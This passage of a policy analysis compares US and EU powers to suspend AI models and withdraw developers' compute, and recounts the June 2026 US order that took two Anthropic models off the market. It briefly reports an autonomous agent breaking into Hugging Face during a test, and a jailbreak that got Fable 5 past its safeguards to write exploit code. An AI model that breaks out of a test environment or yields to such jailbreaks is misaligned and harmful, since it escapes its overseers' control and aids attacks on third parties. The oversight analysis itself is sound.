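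The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing. Lieu and his co-sponsor Nathaniel Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that it is unclear whether the bill would have covered this breach, because it began in an internal test of an unreleased model. A developer could argue that the whole episode was part of the test. The better argument is probably that the test ended when the agent entered Hugging Face's systems, but the bill should specify when a test ends.

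The order must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and operating data, notify users as far as practicable and confirm compliance. Homeland Security would verify compliance by audit or inspection. When writing the rules, the department must consider a graduated approach that includes slowing a system down, reducing its compute, disabling one capability or moving dependent operations to a backup or an earlier version. For the hospital software, switching to an earlier version of Wren could be far less disruptive than losing the model altogether.

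Review would begin sooner than under the FRONTIER Act. A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the Secretary has five days to reply, after which the request counts as rejected. The company can also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order, and the bill does not require it to wait for a later, final order. Neither step automatically suspends the order. The bill sets no expiry date and no criteria for lifting an order, so a company that had repaired its model would depend on the Secretary or the court to end the suspension. Violating an order carries a civil penalty of up to $20 million a day, twice the daily maximum for a single violation under the FRONTIER Act.

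Under the Kill Switch Act, Homeland Security could subpoena documents and testimony, but it would have no general right to test a model. If Wren had never caused a covered incident, Larkfield could refuse evaluations indefinitely without giving the department grounds for a shutdown.

### Europe's broader power

Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it. Although this is formally a request, a provider that ignores it can be fined as much as one that refuses to give the Commission access to its model for evaluation.

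Any measure the Commission requests must be "necessary and appropriate". The article lists three kinds of request, and only one expressly depends on an evaluation. The Commission may ask a provider to reduce a risk if the Commission's evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk in the EU. It may also ask for restriction or withdrawal, which the wording does not tie to a completed evaluation. Finally, it may ask a provider to comply with Article 53, which includes a duty to cooperate with the Commission as it exercises its powers.

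Together, these provisions give the Commission an argument for suspending Wren over a refusal. It could first ask Larkfield to cooperate and, if that failed, ask it to restrict Wren until the evaluation was complete. The argument is plausible but untested. Larkfield would object that withdrawal is a response to risk, that the AI Act already provides a fine for refusing access, and that EU law requires a measure to go no further than necessary. A restriction on new customers would be easier to defend than a complete withdrawal.

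The procedure is less detailed than the FRONTIER Act's. Before making a request, the AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding. Article 93 sets no maximum duration for a restriction, no date for reviewing it and no criteria for lifting it. A provider can challenge a binding decision in the EU's General Court within two months, but the measure continues unless the court suspends it.

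| | FRONTIER Act, section 8 | AI Kill Switch Act | EU AI Act, Article 93 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Imminent catastrophic risk | A covered incident has occurred | Measure is necessary and appropriate |
| Who decides | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Homeland Security | European Commission |
| Main addressee | Frontier developer | Company offering the system to others | Provider of the model |
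| Duration | Up to 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 days | No stated limit | No stated limit |
| Review | Hearing at Commerce, then federal district court | Reconsideration by the Secretary; federal appeals court | EU courts |
| Maximum civil penalty for disobedience | $10 million per violation per day | $20 million per day | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
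| Is refusal alone enough? | No | No | Arguably |

### Where the American bills stand

Neither American bill had become law by early December 2026. The FRONTIER Act had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by mid-November, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that the Act's lead sponsor, Republican Jay Obernolte, had hoped for a hearing that month and said the wider package of AI bills could be combined in time for a floor vote in December.

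His Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, has since begun to rewrite it. On 19 November she published a summary of a new version that would let states keep laws more protective than the federal one instead of overriding them. She had not published the full text ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan may proceed without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The new version would also expand incident reporting and add audits for AI systems that help build their successors. These accounts mention no change to the emergency orders, so the July text remains the best guide to section 8.

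The Kill Switch Act is in the House Homeland Security Committee. Broadband Breakfast reports that Lieu, whom House Democrats elected caucus chair in November, wants it passed before this Congress ends on 3 January. If it doesn't pass by then, it will have to be reintroduced in the new Congress. Democrats will control both chambers, but they will still need the Republican president's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

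### Orders addressed to suppliers

The order described so far mainly requires the developer to act. If Larkfield refuses to close its API, the government can seek fines and an injunction, or turn to the cloud company that runs Wren. The cloud company can stop the service without Larkfield's consent, but it has broken no duty and may know nothing about the dispute. A law that covers suppliers must specify when they have to act and exactly what they have to do.

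The FRONTIER Act reaches cloud companies indirectly, because an emergency order also binds anyone who has "actual notice" of it and acts in concert or participation with the developer in the suspended activity. American courts use similar wording in injunctions to stop defendants from acting through others. A cloud company that received the order and went on serving Wren to customers would seriously risk the $10 million daily penalty. It would not necessarily have to close Larkfield's whole account, because storing records or running an unrelated program is not participation in deploying Wren.

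The bill requires Commerce to serve orders only on the developer and to publish only final orders, so the cloud company might not learn of a provisional one. The department would be wise to send the company a copy if it wants to bind it during the first 45 days. It is also uncertain what counts as participation. A firm that resells Wren through its own platform helps to deploy it, but it is less clear that the hospital software company does so by merely continuing to send requests.

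Under the Kill Switch Act, a supplier can itself be an addressee if it operates Wren or a system that incorporates it, offers it to others through an interface or hosted service, and meets the revenue threshold. That could include a large cloud company that sells access to Wren under its own brand. A company that only rents out chips would be harder to fit into the definition.

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required compute suppliers to prepare for shutting off a customer's access. It covered operators of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. When a customer used enough compute to train a model covered by the bill, the operator would have had to collect identifying information, assess whether the customer intended to train such a model, and keep records for the state Attorney General.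 The operator would also have had to be able to promptly shut down any resources being used to train or operate models under that customer's control.

That last duty was to be able to shut down a customer's servers. SB 1047 did not create an agency that could order a shutdown whenever a developer refused an evaluation, though the Attorney General could have asked a court for an injunction over breaches of the bill. Such a duty would still complement a power to suspend access, because a cloud company that has never identified a customer's servers or planned how to stop them may be unable to carry out an order quickly, or may cut off more than the order requires.

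Executive Order 13984 comes closer to a direct order against an account. President Trump signed it in January 2021 to stop foreign hackers from renting American cloud servers. It directed the Commerce Department to write rules allowing the department to impose "special measures" on American cloud providers. These measures could prohibit or set conditions on opening or maintaining accounts for a particular foreign person or for foreign persons in a particular country.

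The trigger is misuse of cloud services. Before restricting a particular foreign person, the Secretary must have reasonable grounds to conclude that the person has an established pattern of obtaining American cloud services for malicious cyber activity, or of offering services that others use for it. The order would not cover Larkfield if it were American, or if it were foreign and had only declined a test. The order is more useful as a drafting model, because it applies restrictions to the account and allows conditions short of closure. It also requires the Secretary to consider the effect on legitimate business and whether a measure would put American cloud providers at a serious competitive disadvantage.

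Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 gives suppliers more protection by having a court decide. Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces the Act against services such as social networks and search engines. If a service breaks an enforceable duty and the breach continues, Ofcom can ask a court for a service restriction order against businesses that help the service operate, such as payment or advertising companies. If such an order is unlikely to be enough, Ofcom can seek an access restriction order, which may require internet providers or app stores to block the service.

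Ofcom normally has to show more than the original breach, for example that the service ignored a formal decision requiring it to comply, or that the risk of harm justifies going to court without waiting for such a decision. The court must find the order appropriate for preventing harm to people in the United Kingdom and proportionate to the risk. It must also consider the rights and obligations of the service, the supplier and British users. The court can make interim orders in urgent cases.

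An AI law could adapt this sequence for developers who refuse evaluation. The developer would first receive a binding decision requiring it to give evaluators access. If it still refused, a court could order a named cloud company to disconnect specified resources. But the British test still requires the court to consider harm. For a court to suspend Wren without evidence that it is dangerous, Parliament would have to make preventing evaluation a sufficient ground by itself, or tell the court how to weigh a risk that the developer has kept anyone from measuring.

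Ofcom appears not to have obtained a service or access restriction order under the Act by the end of 2025, relying instead on investigations and fines. In October 2025 it fined the American message board 4chan £20,000, plus a daily penalty, for failing to answer requests for information. 4chan had already sued in an American court to dispute Ofcom's authority over the site. A regulator may struggle to collect a fine from a company with no staff or assets in the country, but an order against a domestic internet or payment provider does not depend on the company's cooperation.

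## How compute is withdrawn, and which developers it can reach

A cloud company that receives a lawful order against a developer has to work out which accounts and machines the order covers, restrict them, preserve the evidence and report back. It already has most of the tools to do this, because it bills for chips by the hour and cuts off customers who don't pay. Reaching every developer is harder, because some leading developers own their data centres and others could move part of their work abroad.

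### What the provider does with an order

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes four roles that compute providers could play in AI regulation, and an order against Larkfield would draw on all of them. Providers can secure models and data against theft, keep records of who uses how much compute, verify customers' identities and activities, and enforce rules by restricting access.

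The provider would first identify which accounts belong to Larkfield, since some may be in the names of subsidiaries, contractors or resellers. It holds customers' names, billing addresses, payment details and login IP addresses, but customers can fake much of this. If the order listed Larkfield's known affiliates, the provider would not have to guess and might avoid disconnecting an unrelated company.

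The provider would then find the relevant workloads (computing tasks such as training a model or answering customers' requests) and limit or stop them. Heim and colleagues consider it highly feasible to revoke a customer's access, since providers control the hardware physically and through software. In 2024, however, a provider could not block one particular model without looking at the customer's code or data. If an order covers Wren but not Larkfield's other models, either Larkfield has to identify the machines that run Wren or the provider has to stop machines that may be running something else.

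A provider can stop the chips without deleting anything in storage, and the order should forbid deletion. The stored files include Wren's weights and the internal test records the evaluator asked for, so losing them could make the evaluation impossible. Providers also meter the data that leaves their clusters, so they could report an unusually large transfer, which might mean Larkfield was moving Wren elsewhere.

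Finally, the provider would tell the authority what it had restricted, when, and what was still running. The authority could check this against later usage records.

### What billing and hardware data reveal

A provider can estimate how much compute a customer has used without seeing any code. It multiplies the number of chips by their top speed, the time the customer had them and the share of that speed the customer probably achieved. Suppose Larkfield rented 50,000 chips for 60 days, each capable of 10^15 operations per second, and achieved 40% of that speed:

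50,000 × 10^15 × 5.18 million seconds × 0.4 ≈ 10^26 operations

Both S. 2938 and section 8 of the FRONTIER Act begin to apply at that size of training run. The estimate is an upper limit for any single model, because Larkfield may have divided the time among several jobs. Readings from the chips, such as how busy they were and how much data moved through their memory, would make the estimate more precise.

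The provider can probably also tell whether a customer is training a model or serving one to users. In a typical large training run in 2024, tens of thousands of chips worked at a fairly constant rate, exchanged data in regular patterns and sent little to the internet. A model serving users sends and receives internet traffic all day. Six commercial providers told Heim and colleagues that they often already collected this kind of usage data to improve their services.

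The evidence that software can do this sorting reliably is weaker. Programs trained on a public collection of more than 3,000 workloads could tell ten types of AI model apart with 95% accuracy. But researchers had mostly run those workloads themselves on a few hardware set-ups, and Heim and colleagues think even a 5% error rate may be too high if each error means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. Training methods also change, and when a model learns by producing many answers and having them graded, its training looks more like serving.

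These errors matter less in Larkfield's case than in a search for unknown developers. The authority already knows who the developer is, so it can require Larkfield to declare what each group of machines is doing, and the provider can check the declaration against the usage data.

Billing and hardware data cannot show whether a developer ran a safety evaluation or what data a model was trained on. The provider therefore cannot detect a refusal itself, and should cut off access only when an authority reports one. Heim and colleagues hope that "confidential computing" will eventually help. It uses a protected area of a chip to prove that a particular program ran, without exposing anything else, so a developer could prove that it ran a named test and got a given result. The developer would still choose which version of the model to test, so this proof would be weaker than giving an outside evaluator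 access.

### From a training cap to a closed account

Providers can do much less than close an account. Heim and colleagues mention withholding large amounts of compute until a developer has the right approvals, slowing its access, limiting certain workloads, shrinking its allocation and switching off a single job. Suppose Larkfield rents 60,000 chips and uses 40,000 for research and training and 20,000 to serve Wren. The authority could choose from these steps:

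| Step | What the provider does | Effect on Larkfield |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on new training | Refuses any new training job above a set size | Wren and smaller experiments continue, but no large new run can start |
| Pause in current training | Stops the run for Wren's successor and keeps its latest saved state | Larkfield loses time but can resume later |
| Smaller allocation | Cuts the total from 60,000 chips to, say, 30,000 | Larkfield decides what to give up |
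| Slower service | Reduces the 20,000 chips that serve Wren | Customers wait longer or reach usage limits sooner |
| Full termination | Revokes all access to chips | Training and serving both stop |

A smaller allocation is the easiest step to verify, because the provider only has to count chips. But it lets Larkfield decide what to cut, which the authority may not want. With 30,000 chips left, Larkfield could keep serving all its customers and train its next model on 10,000 of them, or it could drop most of its customers and continue training almost as before. An authority that wants to protect the hospital software has to limit training specifically, so it depends on the provider's ability to distinguish training from serving customers.

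A limit on research and training compute could be severe without affecting customers. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that serving customers took less than a third of Anthropic's $8.9 billion compute bill in the first half of 2026. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and serving in 2025, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. Epoch AI also estimates that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. A cap on large runs alone would therefore leave much of a developer's research untouched, and the developer could prepare its next model while it argued with the evaluator.

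Terminating all of a developer's compute access for refusing an evaluation can also prevent the evaluation from being run. The evaluator needs chips to run Larkfield's model, Wren, possibly for thousands of attempts at a task, and Larkfield can end the sanction only by making the evaluation possible. Any order should therefore set aside enough capacity for it.

### Knowing who the customer is

Withdrawing compute depends on the provider knowing its customers. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that the US government require providers to check the identity of anyone renting enough compute to train a frontier model. The idea comes from banking, where "know your customer" rules help detect money laundering.

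The threshold would initially be the compute used to train models such as GPT-4, a level only a handful of models had reached at the time. For customers above it, a provider would collect proof of incorporation, the names of directors and the identities of the beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control the company. It would check these against government registers, ask what the compute was for, and watch for usage that didn't match the answer. It would report customers who fitted a high-risk profile set by the government, and refuse or suspend access where the rules required it.

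Egan and Heim were mainly concerned with Chinese companies that could not buy advanced American chips but could rent them. They also suggested that providers could eventually check that a developer was following mandatory safety practices before giving it large amounts of compute. This is close to cutting off developers who refuse evaluation, except that the check would happen before access began. They also drew a warning from banking, where American regulators did not enforce the reporting duties for more than a decade after 1972, and few banks complied until the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985. Cloud companies may also not take such checks seriously until they see a penalty.

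In January 2024, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS, proposed requiring American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to run customer identification programmes. These would have covered only foreign customers, so the checks would not have applied to Larkfield if it were American. President Trump revoked one of the two executive orders behind the proposal in January 2025. The rule appears never to have taken effect. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in an archive of AI policy, still listed it as unfinished in a summary based on a March 2025 copy.

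A narrower version, introduced in November 2026, requires suppliers to get a licence before sending advanced chips to any foreign data centre that they know will provide large amounts of compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China and certain other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that suppliers are expected to keep records of the data centre's own customer checks. If the data centre can't or won't supply enough information, the supplier has to resolve that warning sign before shipping. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a law firm's summary, goes further and says the supplier is presumed to know of a prohibited use.

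A data centre can therefore lose its supply of chips for withholding information, even if nobody has shown that it served a forbidden customer. This is similar in principle to a cut-off for refusing an evaluation, but the rule is based on who owns the customer, not on a developer's safety record.

### Who rents and who owns

Larkfield would be easy to cut off because it rents all its compute from one company. Epoch AI's estimates for five leading American developers show a more mixed picture. They give each developer's compute as the equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip.

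| Developer | Compute used in December 2025, in millions of H100 equivalents (90% range) | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 (1.25–2.19) | Rented, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 (1.01–2.55) | Presumably mostly Google's own |
| Anthropic | 1.19 (0.84–1.72) | Rented, mainly from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 (0.61–1.64) | Presumably mostly Meta's own; Meta also rents from Google and CoreWeave |
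| SpaceXAI | 0.62 (0.55–0.70) | Mostly its own |

OpenAI and Anthropic, which own very little of the hardware they use, accounted for just under half of the total. So an order to outside suppliers could have stopped most of their work, some of Meta's, and little of Google DeepMind's or SpaceXAI's. The ranges are wide, particularly for Google DeepMind and Meta, because neither Google nor Meta discloses how it divides its chips among its AI lab, its other products and, in Google's case, its cloud customers.

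Even a developer that rents all its compute may have several suppliers. Anthropic gets compute from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and between May and October 2026 it signed deals with SpaceX worth up to $120.5 billion, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity*. It has built software that distributes its work across four kinds of chip. An order to Amazon alone might slow Anthropic down, but the company could shift its most important work to its other suppliers. To prevent this, an authority would have to serve orders on all the suppliers at once and cap the developer's total use.

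One of Anthropic's compute suppliers is a direct competitor. The Decoder's *How Anthropic's 80x growth blew past its own infrastructure* reports that Anthropic agreed to use Colossus 1, a data centre with roughly 220,000 Nvidia chips owned by SpaceXAI, which makes Grok. An order to cut off Anthropic's compute would have to go to SpaceXAI, among others, and a careless order against SpaceXAI's data centres could also disconnect Anthropic.

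Cloud companies also sell OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through their own platforms. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that the developer may not control the chips that run its model there. Closing the developer's own account might leave the copies on these platforms running, so an order meant to take a model off the market has to name the platforms too.

The division between renters and owners is also shifting. Under a plan called Anthropic Direct, partners will provide the land and power for data centres and run them day to day, while Anthropic leases the computing capacity inside. UA.News reports that one aim is to depend less on suppliers that compete with Anthropic in AI. The partners could presumably still disconnect the machines. But a firm that provides only the building and power may know little about what the machines are doing, and might be unable to stop a training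 run without stopping everything else.

### When the developer is its own supplier

An order to a supplier works because a separate company has to carry it out. Larkfield's cloud company would lose some revenue by obeying the order, but risk heavy penalties by helping Larkfield defy it. Google DeepMind's compute provider, however, is part of the same corporate group, so if the lab refused an evaluation, the engineers told to disconnect it would work for the company that had decided to refuse.

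Heim and colleagues reject the idea that a company could escape its duties by calling its compute use internal. They also think a developer and its compute provider have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports when they belong to the same firm or have close financial ties. In 2024 they cited OpenAI's relationship with Microsoft and Anthropic's with Amazon as examples of such ties. A cloud company that owns a large stake in Larkfield might read an order as narrowly as it could.

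When a developer supplies its own compute, the authority has to order it directly to limit its use, with penalties for disobedience. The authority also needs ways to check compliance that don't depend on the company's word. Heim and colleagues suggest spot checks, protection for whistleblowers and a register of who holds advanced chips. They would also consider licensing compute providers, as governments license operators of other critical infrastructure. In the longer run, they would consider rules that keep a company's compute business sufficiently independent of its AI lab.

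Inspectors could put meters on the machines a company has declared as its training cluster, and would notice if those machines kept running after an order to stop. They would find it harder to notice if the company moved the same work to another building. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google has the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, roughly a quarter of the world's AI compute. Google uses this compute for search, advertising and cloud customers as well as for its AI lab. An inspector watching only electricity use would struggle to identify one training run, and a general cut would affect millions of people who had never used the model in question.

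The authority could instead block deliveries of new chips, which Heim and colleagues mention as a way to make compute providers comply. This would only slow Google's growth, and it would have to cover more than Nvidia's sales, because almost four-fifths of Google's AI compute comes from chips it designed itself. API suspension is probably more practical against a developer that owns its data centres, since outsiders can easily check whether a model is still on sale.

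### Data centres abroad

The United States has more power over foreign data centres than other governments do. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips. An American order can bind an American cloud company even if the servers are in another country, although that country's law may conflict with the order.

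A European or British authority is in a weaker position. It could order a cloud company's local subsidiary to disconnect Larkfield, but Larkfield might be training its next model in Texas on servers that the subsidiary doesn't control. Closing the API to customers in Europe would be easier to enforce.

Foreign capacity exists outside the five giants. Epoch AI counts dozens of smaller cloud companies that specialise in AI, and projects backed by governments outside the United States made up around 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025. A developer the size of OpenAI would struggle to replace more than a million chips from these sources, especially when compute is scarce. Anthropic ran short of compute in early 2026, and its users complained of outages. A company that only wanted to keep an existing product running would need much less compute.

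Heim and colleagues argue that a scheme in only one country could push both customers and risky projects to places with weaker rules. They suggest an international body modelled on the one that coordinates rules against money laundering. A tougher option would be a "club" of countries that sell advanced chips only to places with similar oversight, though the American chip industry could lose sales and its technical lead as a result.

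The November 2026 rule uses some of the same leverage on chips already installed abroad. If a foreign data centre starts providing large amounts of compute to a restricted company, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer that needs permission. In theory, Congress could extend this to developers under a suspension order. But WilmerHale, another law firm, doubts whether BIS has legal authority for every part of the current rule (*US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). The bureau used to advise that providing computing capacity was not an export. In January 2026 the House voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS clear authority (*House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, 2026), but the bill had not become law by mid-November.

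### Finished models and published weights

Thresholds designed for training are a poor fit for finished models, because running a single copy may take only a few dozen chips. Egan and Heim left the compute used for serving out of their scheme. The November rule sets a much lower threshold, equal to about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Yet that could be enough to run perhaps 20 copies of a model like Wren, which is too few for a popular product but plenty for Larkfield's own programmers or a thief. A threshold low enough to catch a single copy would oblige providers to investigate many ordinary customers. If the main worry is what Wren can already do, the authority therefore also needs to know where its weights are and who can copy them.

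Once a developer has published a model's weights, cutting off its access to compute or APIs does not remove the copies others have downloaded. The case for sanctioning a refusal is also weaker, because an evaluator can download the model and test it without asking. The evaluator would still need the developer's cooperation only for documents, such as records of the training data and of the developer's own tests.

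Published models also limit how long a cut-off can protect the public from a particular ability. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by about four months since January 2026. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts the gap in cyber security at six to seven months in October. If Wren is one of the most capable models and its weights stay closed, taking it away from criminals might give defenders about half a year before a comparable model is free to download. The pressure on Larkfield to accept an evaluation could last longer, since it would still be losing sales and training time.

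### Limits built into chips

Some of these gaps would narrow if authorities could enforce an order through the chips themselves. A chip could be designed to stop or slow down when its digital licence expires, unless an authority renews it. No American law requires this, and the proposal closest to passing deals only with establishing where chips are.

That proposal, the Chip Security Act, dates from May 2025 and aims to stop smuggling to China. Companies could verify a chip's location through inspections, sworn statements or signals from the chip. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes one version of the signal method, in which a trusted server at a known place contacts the chip and the chip replies with proof of its identity. The time this takes limits how far away the chip can be, because no signal travels faster than light. If the reply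 arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres from the server.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026, arguing that its requirements were new, unproven and potentially unworkable. Nvidia seems to have been less pessimistic in private. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, told MIT Technology Review that the company's representatives had said they could comply, though they never put it in writing. Nvidia did not confirm his account. On 30 November it announced that it would require some foreign cloud companies to use its location tool, which CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking* says covers more than 100,000 chips. The objection that tracking is unworkable now looks weak, at least for data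 centres that cooperate.

Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that by early December congressional leaders had agreed to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill. Congress still had to pass that bill. If it did, the government could learn that a chip was in the wrong place but could not switch it off.

Foster plans to go further in 2027 with a bill that would require a licence to operate advanced chips. Each chip would have to verify its licence before connecting. This might reach developers that own their data centres, and foreign data centres too, since the restriction would apply wherever the chips were. It would suit rented compute less well, and closing Larkfield's account would be simpler. A cloud company's chips serve many customers, so disabling the ones Larkfield was using would punish the cloud company while Larkfield moved to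 others.

Licensing faces stronger objections than tracking does. Anyone who broke into the licensing system might be able to disable data centres that hospitals, banks and governments depend on. The US government could turn off foreign buyers' equipment, which would give them a reason to buy chips elsewhere. Older chips without the mechanism would presumably keep working for years, and the mechanism would have to be in Google's chips as well as Nvidia's. An authority that faces a refusal in the next few years therefore can't depend on chip licences, which don't exist yet. It will have to rely on cloud companies for developers that rent, and on direct orders and inspections for those that own their data centres.

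## The June 2026 shutdown of two Anthropic models

The US government has already forced a leading developer to take models off the market. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone that night. The department sent its order to Anthropic, not to its compute suppliers. In effect it was an API suspension, since Anthropic kept its chips and went on selling its other models.

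### Three days on sale

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic put Fable 5 on general sale with strong safeguards. It released Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work. Fable 5's safeguards include classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests that look like preparation for a cyberattack.

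Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get past a model's safeguards. They used it to get Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon told Anthropic about the finding. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned it to White House officials on a call about something else, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did the same day, adding that the cyber abilities of all frontier models worried him. At least five other companies also called officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

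Accounts differ on how much warning Anthropic had. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade the company to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., cited an unspecified national security threat, and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. According to Herrera and Nolan, the company could either fix the jailbreak or remove the models. The first option was hardly realistic, because security experts said such a fix would take weeks, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*.

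The written order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before giving access to either model to anyone abroad or any foreign national anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone. Fable was unavailable by about 10 p.m., nine hours after the 1 p.m. call.

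A government can therefore make a closed model unavailable worldwide within a day, without interfering with any data centre, if the developer obeys. Lutnick's letter threatened civil and criminal penalties for disobedience, so even this cut-off depended on the possibility of prosecution.

The order was also blunt. Officials were worried about foreign misuse, but it cut off American customers and allied governments too. A company that wanted to comply more narrowly would have needed identity checks on all its users, which nobody can build in an afternoon. Andrew Reddie, a Berkeley policy researcher, allows that a total shutdown may also have served a political purpose for Anthropic (Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). Helen Toner, who runs a security research centre at Georgetown University, told The Irish Times that export control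 was "very poorly suited" to the purpose, because it took the model away from allies just when they were supposed to be using it to strengthen their defences.

### What Anthropic is supposed to have refused

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump and formerly his AI czar, gave the administration's account the next day. He wrote that the government had told Anthropic about the jailbreak, and that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused either to fix it or to pull the model. Tom's Hardware reports that Sacks said officials then issued the order "reluctantly" and wanted to lift it once Anthropic had patched the flaw. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a source familiar with the administration's thinking was harsher, saying Anthropic had at first refused to do anything on the grounds that the issue was not real.

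Anthropic described a much smaller problem in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company wrote that the technique had found a few minor vulnerabilities, all previously known, which other public models could find without any jailbreak. No tester had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. Anthropic suspected that no developer could make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, and warned that recalling models over flaws this narrow would stop nearly all new releases across the industry. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had not refused to resolve the issue.

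The evidence on severity favours Anthropic. The company later gave the same task to eight other models, and all of them, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, produced the exploit demonstration. Katie Moussouris, who heads the security firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the researchers had asked questions an ordinary defender would ask. Anthropic had shared the report with her, so she was not an entirely neutral choice, but Toner also expected OpenAI's and Google's models to be capable of similar things. An administration official replied that no other model surpassed the bar Mythos had set. That is a reason to worry about someone removing all of Fable's safeguards, which the Amazon researchers had not done.

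It is harder to tell whether Anthropic refused. Both models were still running when the written order arrived, so the company had declined to withdraw them in the time allowed. Anonymous sources disagree about whether it also refused to work on a fix. It appears to have had no legal duty to withdraw the models or work on a fix before 5:21 p.m., and it obeyed the order within hours.

Anthropic did not refuse an evaluation. According to Anthropic, its own staff, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch. People close to the matter told The Irish Times that Commerce Department agencies had tested the model and approved it for launch. Anthropic says it had explicit government approval.

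One official complaint relates more closely to evaluation. Administration officials told Axios that Anthropic had failed to "honor" the executive order of 2 June, which invites developers to share models with the government up to 30 days before release. But the order was only a week old when Fable came out, and the voluntary framework it called for was still unfinished.

So even by the officials' account, Anthropic refused to repair a flaw that another company's test had found. This complicates any sanction against refusing evaluation, which is meant to let developers stay on the market if they let evaluators in. Anthropic had let them in and still lost its model three days after launch. Unless the law limits what the government can do to a developer that has cooperated, a company like Larkfield may reasonably doubt that cooperation will protect it.

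### How the models came back

By Sunday 14 June Anthropic had sent senior technical staff to Washington. Officials were reportedly demanding safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many experts consider impossible. By Tuesday the talks had reached an impasse.

On 26 June Lutnick reopened Mythos 5 to a list of government-approved organisations and their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's foreign staff. Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, stayed blocked. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Four days later he withdrew the controls on both models, citing a new evaluation of their "diversion risks", as Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports. Fable 5 went back on sale on 1 July.

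In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, but also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding. According to Anthropic, the government's testers at CAISI examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, it is hard to see why the old ones justified a worldwide shutdown.

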